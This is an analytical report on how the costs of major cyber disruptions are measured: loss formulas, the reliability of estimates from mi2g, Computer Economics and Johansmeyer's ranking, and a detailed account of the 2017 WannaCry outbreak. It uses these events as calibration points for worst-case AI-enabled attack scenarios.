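# The largest cyber disruptions on record as a yardstick for worst-case AI scenarios

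## How the size of a cyber disruption is measured

A cyber disruption is a failure of computer systems, through attack or accident, that stops organisations from doing their normal work. The best-known cases of the past decade are WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of malicious software in 2017; the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in the eastern United States in 2021; the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments for American hospitals and pharmacies; and an accident the same year caused by a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. Forecasters of AI-enabled attacks check their numbers against these events because they have little else to use.

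OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities in its models, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A natural way to check a scenario that predicts a $300 billion loss from one attack is to compare it with the costliest single cyber event so far. That event is often said to be NotPetya, at almost $10 billion, a figure that *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), repeats from earlier reports. By that figure, the predicted loss is about thirty times larger than NotPetya's.

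A past event used in this way is a calibration point, because its measured size helps a forecaster judge whether an estimate for a hypothetical event is plausible. The largest effect that has occurred is the demonstrated ceiling, though larger effects are possible. CISA points out that even a rich historical record would show only one of many possible outcomes, and that attackers adapt, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next. Still, anyone who proposes a loss thirty times the demonstrated ceiling should explain what would be different, and the comparison is valid only if both figures measure the same thing.

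*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total combines many frauds and break-ins, none of which accounts for more than a small part of it. It also leaves out business interruption, which is usually the main cost of an outage.

### Whose loss, and what kind

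Direct loss is the lost output and repair costs of the organisations whose own systems failed. Downstream loss falls on the customers, suppliers and members of the public who depend on them, such as a factory whose parts do not arrive or a patient whose pharmacy cannot process a prescription. Economic loss is the total of the two, insured or not. Insured loss is the part that insurers pay, which can be small. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published two cyber scenarios in 2017. CISA estimated that insurance would have covered 13 to 17 per cent of the loss from the failure of a cloud provider and 7 per cent of the loss from an attack on a widely shared software flaw.

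Other writers use the word "direct" differently. Stephane Hallegatte of the World Bank, in a summary for the Financial Protection Forum, applies it to assets that a disaster destroys and treats lost production as indirect. Lukosiute and colleagues apply it to money that passes from a victim to a criminal. Insurance terms come closer to the distinction between direct and downstream loss. *Improving Catastrophe Modeling for Business Interruption Insurance Needs* (Rose and Huyck, 2012) separates "ordinary" interruption, which starts with damage to a firm's own property, from "contingent" interruption, which reaches the firm through its suppliers or through infrastructure such as power and water.

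Figures also change over time. CISA's study lists the loss from NotPetya at the drug company Merck as $310 million in a table and more than $1.3 billion in a footnote. The first figure comes from a source from 2017, the year of the attack, and the second from one from 2019.

Theft and ransom should be counted separately from other losses. If a company pays a criminal $10 million, the company loses that money, and so does its country if the money goes abroad. For the world as a whole, the payment is a transfer, because the criminal gains what the company loses and no production is lost. The costs around the payment, such as idle staff, investigators and rebuilt servers, are losses for the company, the country and the world.

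Some of the output a disruption prevents is only delayed, while the rest is lost. A car plant can build on Saturday the cars it missed on Wednesday, but a hotel can't go back and sell a room that stood empty on Wednesday night. Disaster economists call this catching up "production recapture", and it usually means overtime or extra shifts. Rose and Huyck explain that insurers reduce a claim by any sales the firm recoups after the interruption. This takes some judgement, since a firm may be busy after an outage for unrelated reasons. IRMI's *Calculating Makeup in Business Interruption Claims*, a guide for insurance professionals, warns against treating every later rise in revenue as recovered loss.

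Other kinds of adaptation can reduce a loss just as much. REMI's *Modeling Economic Resilience to Disasters* (2019) gives the example of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. Business interruption would have cost $43 billion if all the firms in the area had gone out of business. But 95 per cent of the 1,100 firms survived by relocating, most within two to four months, and the loss was $12 billion. Assuming that the displaced firms would stay shut would have overstated the loss by a factor of about three and a half.

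### A formula for the loss

These distinctions fit into one line:

**Loss = N × V × s × d × u + R**

Here N is the number of organisations affected, V the value each normally produces in a day, s the share of that production interrupted, d the number of days the interruption lasts, u the share of missed output that is never made up, and R the cost of repair. V should be value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, because using sales would count the same steel twice, once at the mill and again in the car.

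In a hypothetical example, a software failure hits 1,000 firms that each produce $1 million of value a day, and half of their work stops for six days. This interrupts $3 billion of output. The firms later make up 60 per cent of it, so $1.2 billion is permanently lost. They also spend $200,000 each on repairs, or $200 million in total, which brings the direct loss to $1.4 billion. The same calculation for their customers and suppliers gives $600 million. Insurers pay out $300 million, and the firms also pay $100 million in ransom.

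| Figure for the invented event | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted output | All work that stopped, including work done later | $3.0 billion |
| Economic loss | Direct and downstream loss | $2.0 billion |
| Bill to the affected firms | Direct loss plus ransom | $1.5 billion |
| Direct loss | Lost output and repair at the affected firms | $1.4 billion |
| Insured loss | Payments by insurers | $0.3 billion |

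All five figures are correct, even though the largest is ten times the smallest. Any of them could appear in a headline as "the cost of the outage".

The formula's first five terms are multiplied together, so overestimating each by a factor of two makes the estimate of lost output 32 times too high. The term u is especially hard to estimate because its value depends on whose loss is being measured. If a customer switches from a disrupted airline to a competitor, the first airline never recovers the sale, but the economy loses little. Adding up the losses that individual firms report therefore tends to overstate the total, unless unreported downstream losses outweigh this effect.

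Different kinds of malicious software affect different terms. A worm raises N because it spreads from machine to machine by itself. A wiper raises both d and R because it destroys data or makes machines unusable, with no working way to recover them. Ransomware locks data so that attackers can demand payment for its return. One program can be more than one of these, and a faulty update from a trusted supplier can raise N as fast as a worm can.

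### When is a service restored?

The days in the formula are hard to count. Restoration time runs from the first failure until a service works again, but that may mean partial or full service, so each needs its own date. *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters* (Rose, 2018) describes business interruption as beginning when the disaster strikes and continuing until the system has recovered or settled into a "new normal". The loss depends on how output recovers during that period as well as on how long the period lasts. A service that fails completely and comes back at a steady rate over ten days loses five days' worth of output. In an example about hurricane damage to a food company, Rose and Huyck counted every day up to full recovery as a complete shutdown, and acknowledged that this ignores whatever the plants could produce in the meantime.

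Two durations often cited for past events are shorter than the disruptions themselves. The "78 minutes" of the CrowdStrike outage is how long the company was sending out its faulty update. Machines that received it stayed down for hours or days until somebody repaired them, in many cases by hand, so using 78 minutes as d in the formula gives a result that is far too small. The "six days" of the Colonial Pipeline outage run from the operator's shutdown of the line to the restart of pumping, but filling stations were short of fuel for longer.

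### Comparing different years

Losses from 2003 and 2024 need to be adjusted before they can be compared. Adjusting for inflation gives the earlier loss in today's prices, while adjusting for the size of the economy gives the loss that would be the same share of world output today. Suppose an event cost $10 billion when world output was $80 trillion a year. If prices have since risen by 30 per cent, the loss is $13 billion in today's prices. If output, measured in current prices, has grown to $120 trillion, the same share of output is $15 billion. An analyst should use only one of these adjustments, because output in current prices already includes inflation. Neither adjustment accounts for the larger share of the economy that now stops when computers fail.

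CISA made no adjustment because costs accumulate over several years, especially where there is litigation, so no single year offers a starting point. Scaling by output is also a common way to extrapolate from one country to others. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate world losses by multiplying American losses by 3.8, the ratio of world to US output. They note that this method assumes criminals target countries in proportion to their output, though some countries may attract attacks for other reasons.

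### Who produces the figures

Company accounts are the most reliable source for a single firm's losses, but also the narrowest, since they exclude its customers' losses. Auditors focus on amounts large enough to influence an investor, and CISA cites an analysis that put the threshold used by the four biggest accounting firms at 2 to 10 per cent of annual revenue. In eight of the twelve large incidents that CISA examined, the cost was around half a per cent of revenue or less. Audited accounts can therefore omit a separate entry for a loss of a few hundred million dollars. They tend to understate losses, except when a company is pursuing an insurance claim and has an incentive to report a higher figure.

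Government tallies of complaints also understate losses, because most victims never complain. Correcting for this means guessing what share of crimes is reported, and the estimate is very sensitive to that guess. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues show that this implies about $630 billion worldwide if the bureau learns of one crime in ten, and about $70 billion if it learns of nine in ten.

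Victims often don't disclose their losses, so economists have tried to estimate them from share prices. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2018), in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, took 290 news reports of attacks and data thefts at 186 companies and compared each company's shares with the market from the day of the news until a week later. It estimated the national cost at $57 billion to $109 billion for 2016. Share prices reflect costs that are never invoiced, such as the future loss of customers. But the sample consists mostly of very large firms, and the method relies on investors judging the damage within a week, when the company itself often cannot. Some of what one firm loses may also go to its rivals, so the method measures shareholders' losses better than society's.

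Insurance data come from claims and from catastrophe scenarios, which have opposite biases. Claims understate losses because they are capped at the policy limit and cover only the categories of loss the policy names. The scenarios are deliberately severe because they test whether insurers could survive a catastrophe, and CISA rejects them as a baseline for ordinary decisions. Both depend on what the modeller knows about the insured. In the food-company case, Rose and Huyck replaced default data with details of the actual buildings, and the estimated interruption loss from a repeat of a 1916 hurricane nearly doubled, from about $141,000 to $277,000.

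Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a newer kind of estimator, grades cyber events by their economic impact alone. The insurance industry set it up at arm's length, according to Computer Weekly. The grades run from one to five, starting at losses of £100 million and ending above £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. The Centre counts interruption, data restoration, incident response, extortion, transferred funds and downstream effects (Assured, 2025). It excludes fines, liability and harm to individuals. The result is close to economic loss but not identical, since it includes ransom and omits harm to the public.

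Security companies are the least reliable source because they sell protection against the losses they estimate. Their most quoted figure is Cybersecurity Ventures' projection of $6 trillion a year by 2021. Its method was not readily available, and CISA could not reconcile the figure with any other estimate.

CISA's economists reviewed hundreds of publications and found estimates of the annual cost of cyber incidents to the United States ranging from under $1 billion to $242 billion, with outliers of $665 billion and $7.7 trillion. The three largest figures are the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of a single simulation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. CISA concluded that no national total was suitable as a baseline for weighing costs and benefits.

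Estimates for individual incidents vary almost as widely, and the average can be misleading. In one database of 1,900 incidents, the mean loss was $19.1 million and the median was $196,000, because a few huge losses pull the mean far above the typical loss. Those huge losses are the ones that matter for a worst-case forecast, but data on them are the scarcest. The databases also record losses by organisation rather than by attack. For example, CISA's list of large incidents has an entry for Merck but none for NotPetya as a whole.

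The records also lean towards data breaches, because laws oblige companies to disclose stolen personal data, while outages often go unreported. Even banking lacks consistent and comprehensive loss data, according to the Richmond Fed (2020). *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 events, probably the largest collection to cover disruptions as well as breaches. It finds that business disruptions are infrequent but can be very costly, and that events which strike several organisations at once cost more. In its data, malicious incidents cost less than accidents on average, but more than accidents among the most expensive events.

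## The computer worms of 1998 to 2008 and the disputed cost record

In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Many writers have repeated the claim, but nobody could check it without a list of other attacks and their costs. Tom Johansmeyer, a doctoral researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, has since compiled one. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) gives costs for 24 events since 1998, and NotPetya ranks tenth.

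| Event | Year | Estimate selected | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $37 billion | $73.0 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | $11.1 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Swen | 2003 | $9.2 billion | $18.1 billion |
| Mimail | 2003 | $8.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
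| StormWorm | 2007 | $10 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Conficker | 2008 | $9.1 billion | $15.9 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10 billion | $13.0 billion |

The 24 losses add up to $356 billion, an average of $14.8 billion, so NotPetya falls below the average. About 82 per cent of the total comes from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the average. Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have become much less severe, and suggested in an article on an earlier version of the list that the "big one" has probably come and gone.

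### How Johansmeyer built the list

He began with 16 events from his previous work and searched the web for more. Many turned up in popular "ten worst viruses" articles, and he then searched for each new name he found. He stopped adding sources when they contained no new events or different estimates. By then he had 93 estimates from 20 sources.

Johansmeyer counted an event if it cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. He adapted this test from the insurance industry's definition of a catastrophe, and chose $800 million over a round billion because it added two events. The requirement for a significant number of victims excludes the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax and the 2025 shutdown of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Johansmeyer (2026) classes both as big single losses in the lecture slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe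 Cost?* Yet the list includes the attacks on Change Healthcare and on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers. In each case attackers broke into one company, and the other victims were its customers. A carmaker's suppliers are victims in much the same sense, so the requirement is hard to apply evenly.

For ten events, Johansmeyer found only one estimate, or several that were nearly identical, and used that figure. For six more, the estimates were close together, and he took the average or the figure from the most credible source. For another seven, the estimates were far apart, so he had to judge the sources. The remaining event was Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, for which a single website gave a range from $250 million to "several billions". He settled on $1 billion, which he called "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". He is open about such choices throughout and invites other researchers to replace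 his figures with better ones.

### What the email worms did

ILOVEYOU appeared in Asia on 4 May 2000 and had spread around the world by that evening. It arrived as an email from someone the recipient knew, with an attachment that looked like a love letter. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony from the US Congress's auditors, explains that opening the attachment made the program send a copy of itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It also overwrote picture, video and music files. A year earlier, Melissa had mailed itself to only the first 50 addresses. Both programs needed somebody to open an attachment, whereas Code Red and SQL Slammer spread from server to server by themselves.

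Klez, SoBig and MyDoom also travelled by email. SoBig's last variant produced so much of it that corporate networks slowed severely and some companies took their mail systems offline, according to *Virus Damage Worst on Record for August* (Gaudin, 2003). MyDoom infected about half a million computers, installed a backdoor on each, and used them to flood the website of the software company SCO with traffic. At its peak, one email in ten carried it, according to *Hackers are still wreaking havoc with MyDoom virus* (Financial Times Service, in The Irish Times). SoBig and another worm, Blaster, shut down American rail services, according to the same report.

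Most of the cost was staff time. GAO asked federal agencies how ILOVEYOU had affected them. The Department of Health and Human Services received about three million copies, and parts of it had disrupted email for up to six days. The Department of Labor spent more than 2,800 hours on recovery, while the Department of Justice estimated 98 hours. NASA found at least 1,000 damaged files and could not recover all of them. The Department of Energy's email slowed, but its critical systems were not interrupted. Route Fifty's *'Love' bug swarms over state, federal agencies* (2000) quotes Missouri's chief information officer calling the virus "a nuisance". It brought down about a dozen of the state government's email networks for half an hour each, and technicians needed about five minutes to clean an infected machine.

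In the loss formula, these worms had a very large N, the number of organisations affected, but a small s, the share of production interrupted. The share of missed output never made up, u, was also small, because someone who can't read email for a morning usually does other work and answers the messages in the afternoon. Companies could not work around NotPetya, a wiper, as easily. The cost of an email worm therefore depends mostly on the price an analyst puts on many small delays. For Code Red, the research firm Computer Economics attributed $1.5 billion of a $2.6 billion total to lost productivity and $1.1 billion to cleaning and inspecting machines, according to Pinsent Masons' *Code Red cost $2.6 billion worldwide*.

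### The figures from mi2g

Most of the largest figures trace back to mi2g, a London security firm that ranked viruses by the damage they caused. Johansmeyer relied on it for SoBig, Klez, Swen and Mimail. His figure for MyDoom is within half a billion dollars of the firm's, and his one estimate for Yaha, another worm in its rankings, almost certainly also comes from mi2g. These six worms account for $243 billion of the $356 billion total.

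mi2g never published its method, but *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a US Congressional Research Service study by Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), describes part of it. The firm gathered information from contacts in banking and insurance and from hackers' bulletin boards, then used secret algorithms to scale up economic data to the whole world, so outsiders could not evaluate its model. Its totals for all digital attacks also included business interruption and falls in share prices. Share prices fall partly because investors expect the interruption to reduce profits, so adding the two counts some of the loss twice.

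mi2g's estimates grew quickly. *Sobig Damage Estimated at $5.59 Billion* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported its total for SoBig on 26 August 2003, and a week later the total was $29.7 billion. Its estimate for MyDoom rose from $400 million on 27 January 2004 to $3 billion the next day, as Loose Wire Blog's *It was bound to happen, and it always pays to be first* recorded, and to $38.5 billion by 1 February. Johansmeyer's figure matches the $38.5 billion, but by 26 February mi2g had raised its estimate to between $69.7 billion and $85.2 billion, according to *NetSky.C Variant Pushes NetSky Family Up Malware Damage List* (Bekker, 2004). Anyone who accepts mi2g's earlier figure has little reason to reject this later range, the top of which is nearly $150 billion in 2025 dollars.

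Johansmeyer found two clusters of estimates for Klez, one around $9 billion and one around $19 billion, and chose the higher because it included mi2g's figure. But *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at $1 Billion* (Bekker, 2003) reported that in January 2003 mi2g had put Klez at $8 billion to $9.9 billion. The two clusters may be copies of mi2g's estimate from different dates.

The MyDoom figure of $38.5 billion is hard to believe. It works out to $77,000 for each of the 500,000 infected computers, though this comparison is a little unfair because the flood of email also delayed people whose machines were clean. Vmyths' *mi2g issues absurdly precise guesstimates* (2005) says that mi2g valued a lost working day at $1,500. At that rate, the total equals about 26 million working days. mi2g reached its figure within a week of the outbreak, so the loss would be equivalent to about five million people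 doing no work that week.

The breakdown by country is even stranger. mi2g put the British loss at $10.3 billion to $12.7 billion, almost as much as the American one, and the German loss at under $1 billion, although Germany had a larger economy than Britain. Britain's economy produced roughly $45 billion a week at the time, so its loss would have equaled about a quarter of a week's national output. The most likely explanation for the gap between the British and German estimates is that mi2g had more contacts in Britain.

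Critics at the time made similar complaints. *Why is mi2G so unpopular?* (Leyden, 2002) described a firm that had run websites about cars and law before it moved into security, and that had warned in 1999 of a millennium virus that never came. *Absurd MyDoom damage values* (Rosenberger, 2004) pointed out that $38.5 billion was more than double the cost of Hurricane Andrew. mi2g's chairman, D. K. Matai, objected in a letter printed in The Register's *Counting the cost of cybergeddon* that his critics were comparing a global estimate with American losses. He conceded that calculating such damage "is not an exact science at all", but argued that it could work very well as a relative indicator. That may be true for ranking worms by the same method, but the NotPetya figure came from a different source, so a comparison between NotPetya and SoBig depends on the absolute amounts.

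Computer Economics, mi2g's main rival, produced estimates very different from mi2g's. Cashell and colleagues printed the two firms' estimates side by side but were missing one for MyDoom, which SC Media's *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage* supplies.

| Worm | mi2g | Computer Economics | Johansmeyer's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | $30.9 billion | $1.1 billion | $37 billion |
| MyDoom | $38.5 billion | $4 billion | $38 billion |
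| Klez | $14.9 billion | $0.75 billion | $18.9 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion | $15 billion |

Computer Economics and mi2g's cost estimates for SoBig differ by a factor of 28. Cashell and colleagues suggest that one firm may have counted several outbreaks as one while the other counted them separately, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. Computer Economics later put the direct cost of all malicious software worldwide in 2004 at $17.5 billion, less than half of what mi2g attributed to MyDoom alone.

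Computer Economics' estimate for ILOVEYOU is still open to doubt. In May 2000 one of the firm's analysts told Voice of America that the worm would cost about $10 billion in a week (Ruston, 2000, *Computer Virus Impact*). The analyst reasoned that 45 million people had received it, about half had suffered a significant delay, and each delay cost about $100. Those numbers multiply to $2.25 billion, which is close to the firm's estimate for the first day, and the rest of the $10 billion was a forecast. GAO noted that early estimates ran from $100 million to over $10 billion and declined to endorse any total.

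Johansmeyer infers from the context of mi2g's estimates that the firm must have had some method. He knows that it had critics, but suggests that their criticism may be the best sign of its credibility. This suggestion is the weakest step in his article, since experts criticise bad estimates at least as readily as good ones. He also calls mi2g the only expert source for Klez, although Computer Economics had published its figure of $750 million by September 2003.

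### Copied figures and errors in the tables

Estimates that don't come from mi2g often come from popular lists. Eight of Johansmeyer's sources cover at least five events each, and he describes them as articles written for broad appeal. Five of his eight estimates for MyDoom are exactly $38 billion. For Nimda, a 2001 worm, he had no basis for choosing between $635 million and $1.5 billion, and took the higher figure. The $1.5 billion came from the website Techopedia in 2012, but Computer Economics had published the same number by 2003. Agreement between such sources is mainly a sign that they drew on one another.

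The nine estimates of ILOVEYOU's cost average $10.6 billion. Johansmeyer chose $15 billion because of a "preponderance" at the high end of the range, where three of the nine estimates fall.

The list also omits events that meet its own standards, such as the NetSky worms and Bugbear. The firm mi2g estimated the cost of NetSky at $4.8 billion or more by February 2004, and that of Bugbear, from 2002, at $2.7 billion. Anyone who accepts the firm's figure for SoBig has little reason to leave these out.

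Johansmeyer's figures also contain arithmetic errors. His summary divides the events into four categories that total $377.9 billion, but the individual events add up to $356.1 billion. The extra $21.8 billion is spread over three of the categories, with $13.7 billion of it in the one where estimates diverge most. Nimda's selected loss is $1.5 billion in one table, $1.5 million in another and $1.1 billion in a third. The inflation adjustment matches the flat 3 per cent a year in his earlier articles, apparently compounded for one year too many on the older events. Neither the errors nor the adjustment changes the ranking, but the adjustment widens the gap at the top. SoBig is 3.7 times as costly as NotPetya before the adjustment and 5.6 times as costly after it.

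The recent entries are too low. The $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare is the top of a range that its owner, UnitedHealth, projected in April 2024, less than two months after the attack, and the company's costs later rose well above it. The figure also excludes the losses of hospitals and pharmacies. For the CrowdStrike outage, Johansmeyer chose $1.7 billion over a rival estimate of $5.4 billion, partly because the lower figure was more consistent with what insurers expected to pay. He tends to select high figures for the early worms and low ones for the events of the 2020s, which exaggerates the decline in losses between the two periods.

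### The comparison with natural disasters

Johansmeyer responds that exaggerated cost estimates would only help his case, because he wants to show that economies can absorb the losses from cyber catastrophes. If SoBig actually cost only $2 billion, economies could absorb it even more easily.

To show how small the totals are, he compares them with the cost of natural disasters in 2024, which he puts at $320 billion, citing the reinsurer Munich Re. The 24 cyber events on his list cost only slightly more than that over 27 years, and the worst single year, 2003, comes to about $130 billion. Munich Re has since given a higher figure for 2024, $368 billion, and a figure of $224 billion for 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Natural disasters in one bad year can therefore cost more than all 24 cyber events, though those in an ordinary year may not. The comparison slightly favours his argument, because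 Munich Re's annual totals include many small disasters, while his list leaves out cyber events below $800 million.

Johansmeyer (2024) argues in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that cyber catastrophes cause smaller losses because people can undo the damage more easily. He contrasts two power cuts. The cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida in 2021 cut off 1.1 million people in Louisiana for more than a week, because crews had to replace more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. Software is usually quicker to restore than a power line, which is a good reason to expect smaller losses from an attack that breaks nothing physical.

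However, the same hurricane casts doubt on his own ranking. Ida cost more than $65 billion, or about $73 billion in 2025 dollars at 3 per cent inflation. By his list, SoBig, which mostly clogged mailboxes, was as expensive as a storm that wrecked buildings and power lines across a dozen states.

His reply also defends only one of his two conclusions, because lower early figures make cyber losses look more manageable but weaken the finding that severity has fallen. Without the six entries that rely on mi2g, the share of losses from 1998 to 2004 drops from 82 per cent to 44 per cent. Average losses still fall, from about $7 billion a year in that period to $3 billion a year afterwards. Computer Economics' *Annual Worldwide Economic Damages from Malware Exceed $13 Billion* (2007) provides some separate evidence of a decline, finding that direct damage fell in both 2005 and 2006. The firm attributed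 this to antivirus software becoming almost universal in business and to criminals turning from vandalism to making money quietly, but it suspected that indirect losses were rising at the same time. The era of the mass email worm did end, but we can infer little from that about attackers who set out to destroy data or extort a ransom.

### Two possible ceilings

The most expensive cyber disruption on record cost either about $73 billion or about $13 billion, depending on whether the early estimates are right. The lower figure is for NotPetya, which ranks first only if mi2g's estimates and several others are all treated as unproven. Computer Economics' estimate of $8.75 billion for ILOVEYOU would be about $19 billion in 2025 dollars. StormWorm and Conficker also rank above NotPetya, StormWorm on a single estimate and Conficker on four nearly identical ones.

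The evidence favours doing so. Nobody has shown how the early totals were calculated, and the two firms that produced most of them disagreed by factors of roughly 10 to 28 on three of the four largest. The damage that agencies described was mostly delayed email and a few days of cleaning. NotPetya's $10 billion is also rough, though it is an official estimate, and the attack was much closer to those that forecasters of catastrophe have in mind. The choice of ceiling matters a great deal to these forecasters, because a $300 billion scenario is 23 times the lower ceiling but only four times the higher one.

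## WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry was a ransomware worm. On 12 May 2017 it locked the files on several hundred thousand Windows computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin per computer to unlock them. Unlike the email worms of the early 2000s, it spread without anyone clicking on anything. Estimates of its worldwide cost range from $500 million to $8 billion. The damage to one large victim, the National Health Service (NHS) in England, is much better documented.

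### How it spread

Windows computers share files over a network through a protocol called Server Message Block. Many versions of Windows had a flaw in this protocol that let an outsider run software on the computer. The US National Security Agency had built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and leaked it in April 2017, as TechCentral reported. WannaCry used EternalBlue to install itself on a computer, then tried random internet addresses to find more machines with the same flaw.

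Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, two months before the attack. About 98 per cent of the affected computers ran Windows 7, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Microsoft still supported Windows 7, so most victims could have protected themselves by installing the patch. Early reports blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, but on XP the worm tended to crash the machine before it could lock any files.

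*Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis*, a study by CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, attributes the attack to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Early evidence included an unusual routine that a February 2017 version of WannaCry shared with older Lazarus software, which used it to disguise its traffic as ordinary encrypted browsing. *WannaCry* (2017), an analysis by Kryptos Logic, the security firm that stopped the worm, cautioned that somebody else could have copied the routine.

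The attack failed as a way of making money. The attackers had received 327 payments by mid-June, and a coding error kept them from seeing which victims had paid. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Risk Outlook 2018* (2018), written with the risk-modelling firm RMS, put the takings at under $150,000 and suggested that the real aim may have been sabotage.

The usual count is 200,000 to 300,000 machines in about 150 countries, but it is uncertain because internet addresses don't correspond exactly to machines. All the computers in an office may share one public address, while a single home computer may use several in a week. In May, Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had locked a few hundred thousand machines. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017), given to Congress a month later, says that one to two million might have been affected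 on the first day. The firm inferred both figures from traffic it recorded after the worm had stopped locking files.

### How it ended

WannaCry began by trying to connect to a web address made of random-looking letters. It shut down if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to spread and lock files. Nobody owned the address, so at first the connection always failed.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic, learned at about 2:30 pm that hospitals across the country were reporting infections. He obtained a copy of the worm, found the address in it and registered it for £8.50. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which he wrote as MalwareTech, he explains that this was routine. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, because the owner of an address can count the infected machines that contact it and sometimes take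 control of those machines. He did not know that registering this one would stop the worm, and a colleague told him that it had set off the encryption. Hutchins then ran the worm twice, and it locked his test files only when it could not reach the address.

According to internet traffic records, the outbreak began at about 8 am Universal Time. Neino put the registration at about 10 am on the US east coast, or 2 pm Universal Time, so the worm ran freely for roughly six hours. Researchers understood what the registration had done that evening, which many accounts give as the time the worm stopped.

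Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy defence against researchers like him. Researchers run malicious software on isolated test systems, some of which answer requests for any web address, even one that does not exist. A malicious program can therefore request an address nobody owns and quit if it gets an answer, before anyone can study it. Another malicious program, Necurs, does this with five random addresses. WannaCry's creators used a single fixed address that anyone could buy. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions another theory, that the creators wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. It also argues that somebody was bound to register the address eventually, since researchers do this all the time.

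The size of the event depended on two accidents. The worm had a weakness that its creators could easily have avoided, and a researcher happened to find it on the first afternoon. A few hours made a difference. American companies mostly escaped, and in England, 29 of the 34 hospital organisations with locked machines were in the north, the Midlands and the east. Health officials believe this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

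### A worm without the switch

Kryptos Logic suggested that WannaCry could have infected tens of millions of machines without the switch. In the month after the registration, the firm blocked more than 60 million infection attempts. Neino estimated that these could have affected at least 10 to 15 million systems.

These numbers probably overstate what an unstoppable WannaCry would have done. The blocked copies did no visible harm, so owners had no reason to act, and the worm could infect the same machine repeatedly. Owners whose files were locked would have disconnected their computers and repaired them. Defenders also moved quickly once they knew of the danger. Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP straight away, and 44 per cent of English family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches by Sunday evening.

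However, the switch was fragile. Unknown attackers flooded Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic, and if the servers had failed, the worm would have started locking files again. Anyone with basic skills could also have removed the check from the code. Instead, whoever released the next versions put in new addresses. The security firm Check Point registered one of them on 15 May, as it announced in *WannaCry* (2017). Those versions had hardly spread by late May, but WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years later, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*.

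Two groups of modellers have estimated the loss from a worse WannaCry, but neither isolated the effect of the kill switch. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that the loss would have been perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion if there had been no kill switch and the attack had come before the patch. That is six to twelve times its estimate of the actual loss. CyberCube made the attack worse in four cumulative steps and estimated how many American companies would be affected and how many would claim on their insurance.

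| Change to the attack | Companies affected | Companies claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft gets no early warning, so the patch comes late | 3,300 | 940 |
| The worm also has no kill switch | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| No patch exists when the attack begins | 7,500 | 3,700 |
| The worm is also better written | 33,800 | 16,500 |

In this model, removing the kill switch increases the number of affected companies by about a third, while better programming multiplies it by four and a half. These results depend on assumptions about how fast each version would spread, but it is plausible that better programming would have the larger effect, because a worm with several ways of moving through a network can reach machines that are patched against EternalBlue. NotPetya, which reused EternalBlue six weeks later, also had other ways to spread.

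CyberCube estimates the insured loss at $4.5 billion to $7.4 billion after the second step and about $35 billion after the fourth. Both figures cover only American insurers and assume 2024 levels of cyber insurance, so they can't be compared directly with estimates of the worldwide loss in 2017. The firm rejects the idea that the world narrowly missed the $35 billion version, which has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of happening each year in its model.

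### The English health service

*Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. Of these, 34 reported that the worm had locked their devices, and 46 reported disruption without infection. Some of the 46 had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time, and some could not open records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

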